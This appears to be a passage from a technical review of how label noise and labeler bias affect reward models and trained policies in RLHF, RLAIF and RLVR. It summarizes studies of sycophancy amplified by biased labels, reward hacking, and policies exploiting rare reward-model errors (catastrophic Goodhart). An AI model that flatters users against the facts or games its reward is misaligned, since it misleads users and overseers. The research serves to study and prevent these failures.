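The Borda count can also fail to reflect how much a response matters to each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Reading about the grant is a slight nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority, but each label records only which response a user preferred. The reward model therefore learns to favour responses that leave the grant out. In the example with readings A and B, the stronger preference won because it made the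 verdicts more certain. Here every user's verdict is already certain, so the strength of a preference has no effect on the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Position bias as noise or as preference

Position bias can act as noise or become a learned preference, depending on how the pipeline orders the responses. Suppose a labeler adds two points to the score of the first response, and the pipeline randomizes the order. When the true score gap is 0.5, the better response wins 55% of the labels, compared with 62% without the bias, as if 28% of the labels had been flipped at random. When the gap is 4, it wins 94% instead of 98%, as if about 4% had been flipped. The bias therefore adds more noise to close pairs, but the better response still wins most of the labels at any gap.

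Suppose the pipeline always shows one model's responses first, and they are one point worse than the other model's. Because they come first, the labeler treats them as one point better, so they win 73% of the labels. If the text contains signs of which model wrote it, such as a habit of opening with a summary, the reward model can learn to reward that habit. If the same policy writes both responses under the same settings, their order is unrelated to their content, so a fixed order adds only noise.

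*DIAL* (2026) tested one-sided ordering with verdicts from five AI labelers and a small number of human judgments. It kept every verdict from one display order but only 5% from the swapped order. Methods that ignored display order got worse, while the paper's own method, which estimates each labeler's position effect, remained stable.

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes any link between position and source. If a tie counts as half a win for each response, each label varies less than under random ordering, but the average label is the same, so the reward gap is just as compressed.

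The direction of position bias is hard to predict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most labelers favoured the first position. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini also preferred the first response, on 21 of 29 questions. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second position. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

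Position bias can be large for long responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. A pipeline that labeled each pair once, in random order, would flip the labels on about 28% of the dataset's pairs from this cause alone.

Position bias also occurs in pairs that aren't close. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a model compare scientific papers and found that swapping their order changed the model's verdict less often when the papers' review scores were further apart. The relationship was statistically significant but weak.

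The effect of position can also depend on content. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found order effects when only one response displayed citations, but the labelers it checked always declared a tie when both responses were the same plain text, so a test with identical responses would have missed the problem. Random ordering may not turn this kind of effect into pure noise. If citations added two points in first position and nothing in second, a response with citations would win 69% of labels against an equally good one without them, and the reward model would learn to reward citations.

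### Labels that favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from the labels to the reward. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They measure labeler bias as the log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, this average exactly equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards, so all of the bias passes into the reward even without sampling error.

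A labeler that favours agreement will prefer one answer for a user who believes a claim and the opposite answer for a user who denies it. Together, the two labels favour neither side of the issue, but both train the reward model to score agreement with the user more highly. Including users on both sides therefore doesn't cancel the bias towards agreement.

As with the two readings of a principle, rare but decisive verdicts can outweigh frequent mild ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56% of the comparisons, but their mean reward is 0.24 points lower than that of corrections. The mean reliably predicts which responses optimization will favor only when optimization is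 weak. In this example, best-of-N with a large N would almost always choose an agreeing response, because most agreeing responses score above every correction.

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selected agreeing responses more often as N grew, and on the others it selected them less often.

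These results support the link between reward and behaviour better than the link between labels and reward. The experiment measured finished reward models but not the labels used to train them, so part of the gap may have come from the pretrained networks or limited data. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or models, which might avoid human annotators' biases. But the derivation uses only the label probabilities, so an AI labeler that favoured agreement would have the same effect.

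### Experiments with content-dependent flips

Xu and colleagues used a formula to give each pair a flip probability based on features such as the responses' lengths. They adjusted the formula to flip the desired share of labels, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with DPO on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained policy's implicit reward ranks in the same order as the dataset's original labels. The win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3 judges the trained policy's response better than that of the model before DPO.

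| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

With 30% of labels flipped, DPO on UltraFeedback kept 81% of its original accuracy. Shen and colleagues' reward models, trained on the same dataset, kept 93–95% when 30% of labels were flipped at random. This difference fits the theory, but the studies used different models and training methods, so the type of flip may not explain all of it. Xu and colleagues also removed close pairs before adding flips, which reduced the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. Some of the drop between 0% and 10% flips may come from the smaller dataset.

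The win rates are harder to interpret because accuracy was a poor guide to output quality on both datasets. With 10% flips on HH_Golden, the policy still ranked 94% of test pairs correctly, but its own responses lost to the starting model's about two thirds of the time. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback, accuracy was close to chance, but the win rate was almost as high as with no flips.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random and content-dependent flips more directly, using simulated robots. They flipped the same share of labels in different ways, with the simulator's true reward as the reference. The table gives the final reward with 30% of labels flipped, averaged over five runs.

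| Labels most likely to be flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with the closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs chosen by both criteria | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Content-dependent flips did more damage than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped but not on Walker. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 83 to 228 points, so many of the individual differences are uncertain. All of these runs used RIME, a training method designed to detect and correct random flips. The differences therefore partly reflect how well RIME detects each kind of flip.

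The HalfCheetah results may explain why swapping the pairs with the smallest reward margins did the most harm in Wu's experiment. At a 40% flip rate, the robot scored 270 when the flips fell on pairs of similar movements, compared with 309 for random flips. It scored only 2 when they fell on pairs to which the reward model itself gave similar rewards. This suggests that the harm comes from flipping pairs the model has not yet learned to rank, rather than pairs whose movements are similar. Quadruped showed no such contrast at 40%, so this explanation is tentative.

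### Systematic errors that do little harm

Some systematic errors leave the ranking unchanged, and the harmful ones are those that favour some responses over others. A labeler who doubles every reward gap still ranks the responses in the same order. A bonus for length is harmless if longer responses are better, but it becomes harmful once the policy can add words without adding quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a hidden influence preserves the ranking by average quality if it adds an independent error with the same distribution to every response.

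Errors between nearly equal responses also do little harm, because the slightly worse response is almost as good. Li and colleagues found an extreme case when they used Qwen 2.5 VL models, which can read images, to label pairs in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole. The smallest model's labels were wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. The policy trained on them still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on labels flipped at random at the same rate.

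An overall flip rate close to one half can therefore hide useful labels. Suppose a labeler guesses on nine pairs out of ten, because the responses are so nearly tied that the choice hardly matters, and is right 92% of the time on the rest, where the choice does matter. Its overall flip rate is also 45.8%.

In the same experiment, however, labels from the 32B and 72B models produced worse policies than random flips at the same rates. The 32B model mislabeled only 7% of the CartPole pairs, but the policy trained on its labels scored −158, compared with −22 for random flips at that rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so these reversals may be due to chance. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, no labeler's labels produced a policy that succeeded.

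### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a labeler always picks the longer response. It picks the same response when asked again or when the order is swapped, and its preferences among three responses of different lengths never form a cycle. If the shorter response is better in 30% of pairs, 30% of the labels are flips, but these consistency checks won't detect any of them.

By contrast, a labeler that errs at random 40% of the time would disagree with itself on 48% of verdicts across two runs, so it would fail any test of consistency. But with enough labels and suitably chosen pairs, a flexible reward model trained on its verdicts would learn the correct order. A reward model trained on the consistent labeler's verdicts would learn to score length, and would still get 30% of pairs wrong after a million labels.

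Real labelers can be consistent between runs and still have a strong position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed a verdict between runs in Ayyagari's test, but it had the strongest position bias of three labelers in *BayesJudge*, which used a different dataset. Of 908 comparisons that showed an effect of order, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one.

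Training a model to be more consistent can also strengthen its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models specific faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across different samples or wordings of a prompt. Depending on the method, sycophancy decreased in only 12–42% of runs. Other faults often became weaker, and the two most effective methods reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training reinforces stable faults and suppresses brittle ones. Their models answered users rather than labeling preferences, but a labeler's stable bias towards length or agreement would presumably be just as hard to remove this way.

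## How label noise changes the trained policy

How much label noise harms a policy depends on how training uses the reward model. Randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between reward scores well before they change the order of the scores, so noise that hardly affects best-of-N can noticeably weaken a policy trained with a KL penalty.

### Shrunken gaps and the KL penalty

The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective has a simple form:

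$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This factor depends only on the ratio $d/\beta$, so shrinking every gap to 40% of its true size has the same effect on the optimum as making the KL penalty 2.5 times as strong.

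Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often, and A's true reward is two points higher. Random flips at a rate of 0.25 reduce the learned reward gap to 0.80. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy then produces A 69% of the time instead of 88%, and it gains half as much true reward (0.38 points instead of 0.76). With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A almost every time with either gap. The table gives the share of A at other flip rates, assuming unlimited labels.

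| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.45 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gap | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 96% | 82% | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 50% |

With $\beta = 1$, the policy picks A as often as the labels favour it. A weak penalty magnifies the reward gap that remains after label flips, so flips have little effect until their rate nears one half, and then the policy gets worse quickly. Best-of-4 picks A unless all four draws are B, however small the gap is.

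A developer could compensate for the flips by lowering $\beta$ to 0.4, which brings the policy back to 88%. But the flips shrink larger gaps by a larger factor, so no single value of $\beta$ corrects every pair. If A were four points better, the policy would pick it 93% of the time at $\beta = 0.4$, compared with 98% with clean labels at $\beta = 1$. A lower $\beta$ also magnifies the effect of the reward model's mistakes on the policy. Overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and by 3.5 at $\beta = 0.4$.

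### Normalized rewards

Many pipelines rescale rewards before training on them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Normalization cancels uniform shrinkage of the reward gap. If half the group is A and half is B, A gets +1 and B gets −1, whether the gap between them is 2 or 0.8.

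Rescaling a reward model's scores changes the signal and the errors by the same factor, so it does not cancel the errors. Suppose the true scores of a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between learned and true scores is then 0.89. If flipped labels shrink the signal to 40% of its size and leave the error unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.62, and rescaling the scores does not raise it. Best-of-N sampling picks the same response when all scores shrink uniformly, but its gain still falls roughly in proportion to the correlation.

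Normalizing rewards separately for each prompt can amplify the reward model's errors. If two responses are equally good and the reward model scores one 0.02 higher by mistake, GRPO still assigns them advantages of +1 and −1. As flipped labels bring scores closer together, such errors more often determine which response the policy learns to prefer.

### Small gaps slow training down

Without normalization, smaller gaps also slow training. In the two-response example, plain gradient ascent with no KL penalty takes 2.5 times as long to reach any given share of A when the gap is 0.8 instead of 2.

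Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses the policy currently writes. For language models trained by policy gradient, they showed that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

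$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

This holds for both the gold and proxy rewards, however accurate the reward model is. In the example, a gap of 0.8 cuts the variance to 16% of its original value, which raises the lower bound on training time 1.8-fold.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B-parameter policy with several proxy reward models and used a larger, high-quality reward model as the gold reward. Five of the proxies ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together, and training on it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These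 correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the gold reward. For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies raised the gold reward more than training on it directly. With longer training on proxies, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

High reward variance helps only if it reflects real differences in quality. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most for every starting policy. The gold reward did not rise correspondingly because that reward model was inaccurate.

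None of these experiments used noisy labels, and all of them normalized rewards to a common scale, so uniform shrinkage would have made no difference. Training with the squeezed reward model was slow because the model still gave similar scores to the policy's responses after normalization. Random flips may not cause that problem. At a rate of 0.25, they reduce a reward gap of 4 to 1.05 and a gap of 0.5 to 0.25. If normalization restores the larger gap to 4, the smaller one becomes 0.94, nearly twice its true size. Random flips should therefore slow training mainly in pipelines that don't rescale rewards.

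### Flipped pairs in DPO

In a pipeline with a reward model, a flipped label changes the reward model's scores, and the policy then trains on new responses that it generates itself. DPO instead trains the policy directly on the stored responses, so a flipped label raises the probability of the worse response and lowers that of the better one.

How much a labelled pair changes the policy depends on what the policy has already learned. The pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ is the policy's current implicit reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. At the start of training $h$ is zero, so a correct label and a flipped one have equal and opposite effects. Once the policy favours response A by two points, a correct label for A has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped label for B has a weight of 0.88, so one flipped pair offsets about seven correct ones.

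With unlimited labels, DPO ends at the same policy as the two-stage pipeline, which picks A 69% of the time in the example with $\beta = 1$. Real datasets are small enough that flipped labels can affect the two methods differently. In DPO, a flipped label trains the policy on the wording of a particular bad response, and the policy can memorize that label over repeated passes. A separate reward model can memorize the same label, but this affects the policy only if the error changes the scores of responses the policy generates.

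### Policies trained on deliberately noisy preferences

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how DPO policies respond to different noise rates. They used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests for help. For each task, they trained an 11B-parameter reward model to serve as the gold reward and fine-tuned a 770M-parameter T5 model as the starting policy. The starting policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold reward, corrupted the labels in one of three ways and trained with $\beta = 0.5$:

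- Random noise consists of random flips.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from a Bradley-Terry model and raises the temperature until the target share of labels is wrong.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each response's gold score before comparing the two.

The noise rate is the share of labels that contradict the gold ranking, and the win rate is how often the gold reward scores the trained policy's response above the starting policy's. At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the starting policy with 45% of labels wrong, but lost to it when the labels were completely random.

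This pattern falls between the $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ rows of the table above, where a heavily optimized policy maintains its performance over a wide range of noise rates and then drops steeply. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward model accuracy. Gao and colleagues estimate from published disagreement rates that preference data typically has a noise rate of 20–40%, so many pipelines may operate close to the steep part of the curve. Some of that disagreement reflects differences of opinion rather than noise, which would put those pipelines further from the steep part.

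The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, but Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the rate matters and the type does not is too broad. None of their three types favours a particular kind of response, as a labeler who prefers long answers or agreement with the user would. Under each type, the better response is still more likely to win every comparison. On one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, DPO policies fell below their starting model at much lower rates of content-dependent flips. The two studies used different models and data, but this result is still a reason not to apply Gao and colleagues' curve to biased labels.

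Stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly corrupt close pairs, while random noise corrupts clear pairs as often as close ones. When the researchers kept only the pairs that the gold reward separated with at least 80% confidence, they discarded more than half the data. Policies improved under stochastic and Gaussian noise but not under random noise. Real developers don't have the gold reward, so this filter is more accurate than any they could use.

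A stronger KL penalty did not protect the policies from label noise, and in some of the summarization runs it made them worse. This follows from the shrinkage argument when the noise isn't biased in any direction, because flipped labels already act like a stronger penalty, and increasing the actual penalty keeps the policy even closer to its starting point. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, also lowered performance significantly.

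Later work on other kinds of policy has had more mixed results. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained policies directly on preference labels from a vision-language model. Of these labels, 20–30% were wrong. More dropout helped on some tasks and had diminishing returns on others. Excluding pairs the labeler had called equal consistently improved the policies.

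*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) added noise to the labels for four simulated walking tasks, and every preference-based method got worse as the noise rate neared 50%. It also reports that human labels in two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the simulator's reward 60% and 55% of the time. It attributes its method's weak results there to label quality and treats the walking experiment as confirmation. The comparison is loose, because labels that are wrong more than half the time favor the behavior with the lower simulator reward more often than not. This suggests that the annotators were judging something other than what the simulator rewards.

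### Agreement with people in RLAIF

Lee and colleagues tested whether better AI labels produce better policies. They labelled the same summarization data twice with PaLM 2, once with a basic prompt and once with detailed instructions that asked the model to reason before answering. The first set of labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time and the second 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on the second set 59% of the time.

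That is a large effect for a difference of 1.9 points, and Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies. Part of the effect came from the length of the summaries, and adjusting for it lowered the preference from 59% to 55%. The two sets of labels may also have differed in how extreme their probabilities were, since reasoning before answering tends to make a labeler's probabilities more extreme. The less preferred policy had the more accurate reward model. That model, trained on the basic labels, agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the detailed labels.

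In another of their experiments, by contrast, a 15-point drop in the labeler's agreement with people had no clear effect on the policy. They replaced the large labeler with PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy and agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. The resulting policy beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeler, and the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for length, both figures were 59%. However, comparing the two policies through a common opponent is less sensitive than the head-to-head test.

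Soft labels may explain this. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs. The pipeline averaged the two orders, so the labels for many of those pairs were probably close to 0.5. Measuring agreement turns each average into a binary choice, so a label of 0.51 for the wrong response counts as a full error, even though it has almost no effect in training.

Agreement with people also depends on both consistency and correctness, so 76% agreement could reflect random errors that training averages out or recurring errors that it doesn't. Lee and colleagues found that making labels steadier could reduce agreement. When they sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement was 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% at temperature 1, compared with 78.0% for a single chain at temperature 0. They suspect that higher temperatures produced worse reasoning.

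### Soft and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced RLAIF, an AI labeler compared pairs of responses for harmlessness. When the labeler answered immediately, policies trained using soft labels taken from its probabilities gave much better results than those trained using labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

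When the labeler reasoned first, its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80%, which means replacing any value outside that range with the nearest end of it, improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further. The paper gives no numbers for these comparisons.

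Clamping labels to 40–60% limited target gaps to 0.41, the same ceiling produced by very heavy noise in which 40% of labels are flipped at random. The policies still improved, so shrinking the gaps can evidently be useful by itself when a reward model would otherwise be too confident. Unlike clamping, though, random flips also add errors by reversing some of the preferences.

Clamping discards information. Suppose the labeler concludes that A is better in 70% of its chains of reasoning. Over many similar pairs, unclamped labels average about 0.7, which gives the correct gap of 0.85. Clamped labels average 0.54, which gives a gap of 0.16. Unclamped labels should therefore work better with unlimited data, so clamping probably helped by reducing memorization of single verdicts or by making optimization milder. The reward model also learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for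 harmlessness, and only the AI labels were clamped. Clamping would therefore have made harmlessness count for less against helpfulness, which could also have made the responses less extreme.

*Constitutional AI* also introduced some inconsistency on purpose, by drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each comparison. The researchers found that this made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. Labels that vary with the principle can therefore be better training data than labels that all share the quirks of one wording.

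### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much recent training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of preference labels. In RLVR, a program compares the policy's final answer with a stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Label noise here comes from wrong stored answers. Two studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about how much of this noise training can tolerate.

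Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answers in the training data reduced accuracy at every noise rate they tested. Earlier work had appeared to show that models learn well from a dataset of entirely wrong answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset with GPT-5 Pro, with a second model and by hand, and found that at least 16% of the answers were right. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at several noise rates. Accuracy on mathematics tests fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. At that point, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

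*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported much more tolerance of wrong answers in the training data. In most settings, models trained with up to 30% of the answers wrong performed about as well as those trained on clean data. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science problems with up to 70% wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse starting at 50%.

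| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5B to 8B |
| Training problems | 12,769 with rechecked wrong answers, mixed with clean data | Usually 2,048, all of which the model sometimes solves |
| Wrong answers | Errors written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The trained model's own most frequent error |
| Testing | One answer per problem, temperature 0 | Average of 16 answers, temperature 1 |

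Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tolerating label noise. Zhu and Kang count any measurable loss as damage, while Rahman and colleagues ask whether the model still improves. A loss of a few points at moderate noise rates can therefore count as damage by the first standard and tolerance by the second.

The choice of problems may matter too. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could learn something from every uncorrupted problem. Verification could explain more of the difference. If 16% of their replacement answers were also correct, a nominal noise rate of 70% would mean an actual rate of about 59%. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math models, so the type of model cannot explain their disagreement over Qwen on mathematics.

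In the second study, Llama's training rewards rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, which suggests that it was memorizing the stored answers, right or wrong. Even when its final answer was correct, its reasoning often failed to support it. Rahman and colleagues then gave a 3B Llama base model more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% of the answers wrong, so tolerance of wrong answers depends partly on what a model can do before reinforcement learning starts.

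Errors in real data also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang found and corrected mistakes in 62% of a random sample of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Across five models of 32B to 685B parameters, training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the original. Each model went through the data ten times, so it trained on the same mistakes repeatedly.

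### What wrong answers reveal about preference labels

A wrong stored answer affects training differently from a flipped preference. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the policy sometimes writes 12, sometimes 15 and sometimes 20. If the stored answer is 15, the reward ranks 15 above 12 but is the same for 12 and 20. If the stored answer is a number that the policy never writes, every response gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The damage depends on whether the policy already tends to make the mistake in the stored answer. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model did tend to make that mistake, and it earned 149% more reward on its own wrong answers than on the correct ones because the wrong answers were easier for it to produce.

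When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as the stored answers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. GRPO's normalization may have contributed. If only one response in a group of 16 matches a random answer by luck, it gets a normalized reward of 3.9, while each of the others gets −0.26. A preference-based reward model rarely produces such a large gap from one accidental match.

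The errors also differ in how long they last. Zhu and Kang discuss earlier work by Lv and colleagues, in which models improved even with up to 40% of reward signals flipped at random. If each response's reward flips independently at a rate $\varepsilon$, the average difference between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$ on every problem. This preserves the order of the answers, and the random errors average out over repeated attempts. A wrong stored answer, however, gives the same wrong reward every time. Zhu and Kang argue that practical RLVR has this kind of repeated error because its checkers are deterministic.

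In direct-RLAIF, the labeler judges each new response during training. Its independent sampling errors behave like Lv and colleagues' random flips, while a stable bias behaves more like a wrong stored answer. A flipped label in a frozen preference dataset falls between the two, because correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it.

Both RLVR studies also used tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Zhu and Kang call this a main limitation and leave open whether open-ended tasks show the same sensitivity. Choosing the more helpful of two decent answers is open-ended, and choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers matters much less than getting a mathematics problem wrong.

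## Whether label noise leaves errors that policies exploit

Label noise can weaken a policy's training, but the more serious concern, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* raises, is that noise leaves errors for the policy to exploit. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Flipped labels leave errors in the reward model's scores.
2. The errors differ between responses to the same prompt.
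3. Optimization favours the responses with the highest scores.
4. A response is more likely to have the highest score if the reward model overrates it, so optimization favours overrated responses.

Any real dataset has a limited number of labels, so random flips make some reward scores too high and others too low. With unlimited labels, random flips can compress the scores without changing their order, in which case the highest-scoring response is still the best one. Score errors affect the policy only if they differ between responses to the same prompt, because an error that all those responses share has no effect.

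Steps 3 and 4 describe the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An overrated response may still be good, just as the item may still be valuable. Steps 3 and 4 show only that the selected responses are worse than their proxy reward suggests. Whether they are worse than the policy's responses before optimization depends on the kind of error.

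### Errors that only reduce the gain

Suppose the true scores of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds to each score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $s$. A response with proxy score $u$ then has an expected true score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true score} \mid \text{proxy score} = u] = \frac{u}{1+s^2}$$

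Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a more general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the errors vary as much as true quality does ($s = 1$), half of any proxy score is quality and half is error.

The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so best-of-64 raises the proxy reward by 3.31. Half of that, 1.66, is a real gain in quality, and the other half is the average error in the selected response's score. The policy therefore exploits the reward model's errors and improves at the same time. Selecting with a perfect reward model would have raised quality by 2.34, so the errors reduce the possible gain by about 29%.

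Larger errors shrink the gain in true reward but never reverse it. With $s = 2$, best-of-64 sampling raises the proxy reward by 5.24 and the true reward by 1.05. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that if errors of this kind were the only problem, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. They assume that the errors are independent of the true reward, that the true reward has no upper limit, and that both the errors and the true reward have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. So overoptimization can occur only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

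### Rare but extreme errors

A reward model that scores nearly every response correctly can still cause a decline in true quality. Suppose a reward model scores every response perfectly except the one in 1,000 that contains an odd phrase, which it overrates by 20 points. The responses with the phrase are of average quality. The table compares this reward model with the one that makes a normally distributed error on every response. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

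| N in best-of-N | True gain, no errors | True gain, normal errors ($s = 1$) | True gain, rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.68 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The odd phrase appears in only 6% of searches when N is 64, but in more than 99% when N is 5,000, and best-of-N picks it whenever it appears. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the reward model with rare extreme errors ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly, while the one with normal errors ranks only 75% correctly.

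Kwa and colleagues study a more extreme version, in which the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. They prove that some policies can then reach any level of proxy reward while staying as close as one likes to the starting policy and earning no more true reward than it does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

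A KL penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty is small when a policy makes a rare event more common but still rare. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy that writes responses with errors above 100 one time in 100 raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. If it writes responses with errors above 10,000 one time in 10,000, the proxy reward rises by the same amount and the divergence is less than 0.002 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first of these changes would require a divergence of about 50 nats.

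The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case the true reward could still rise.

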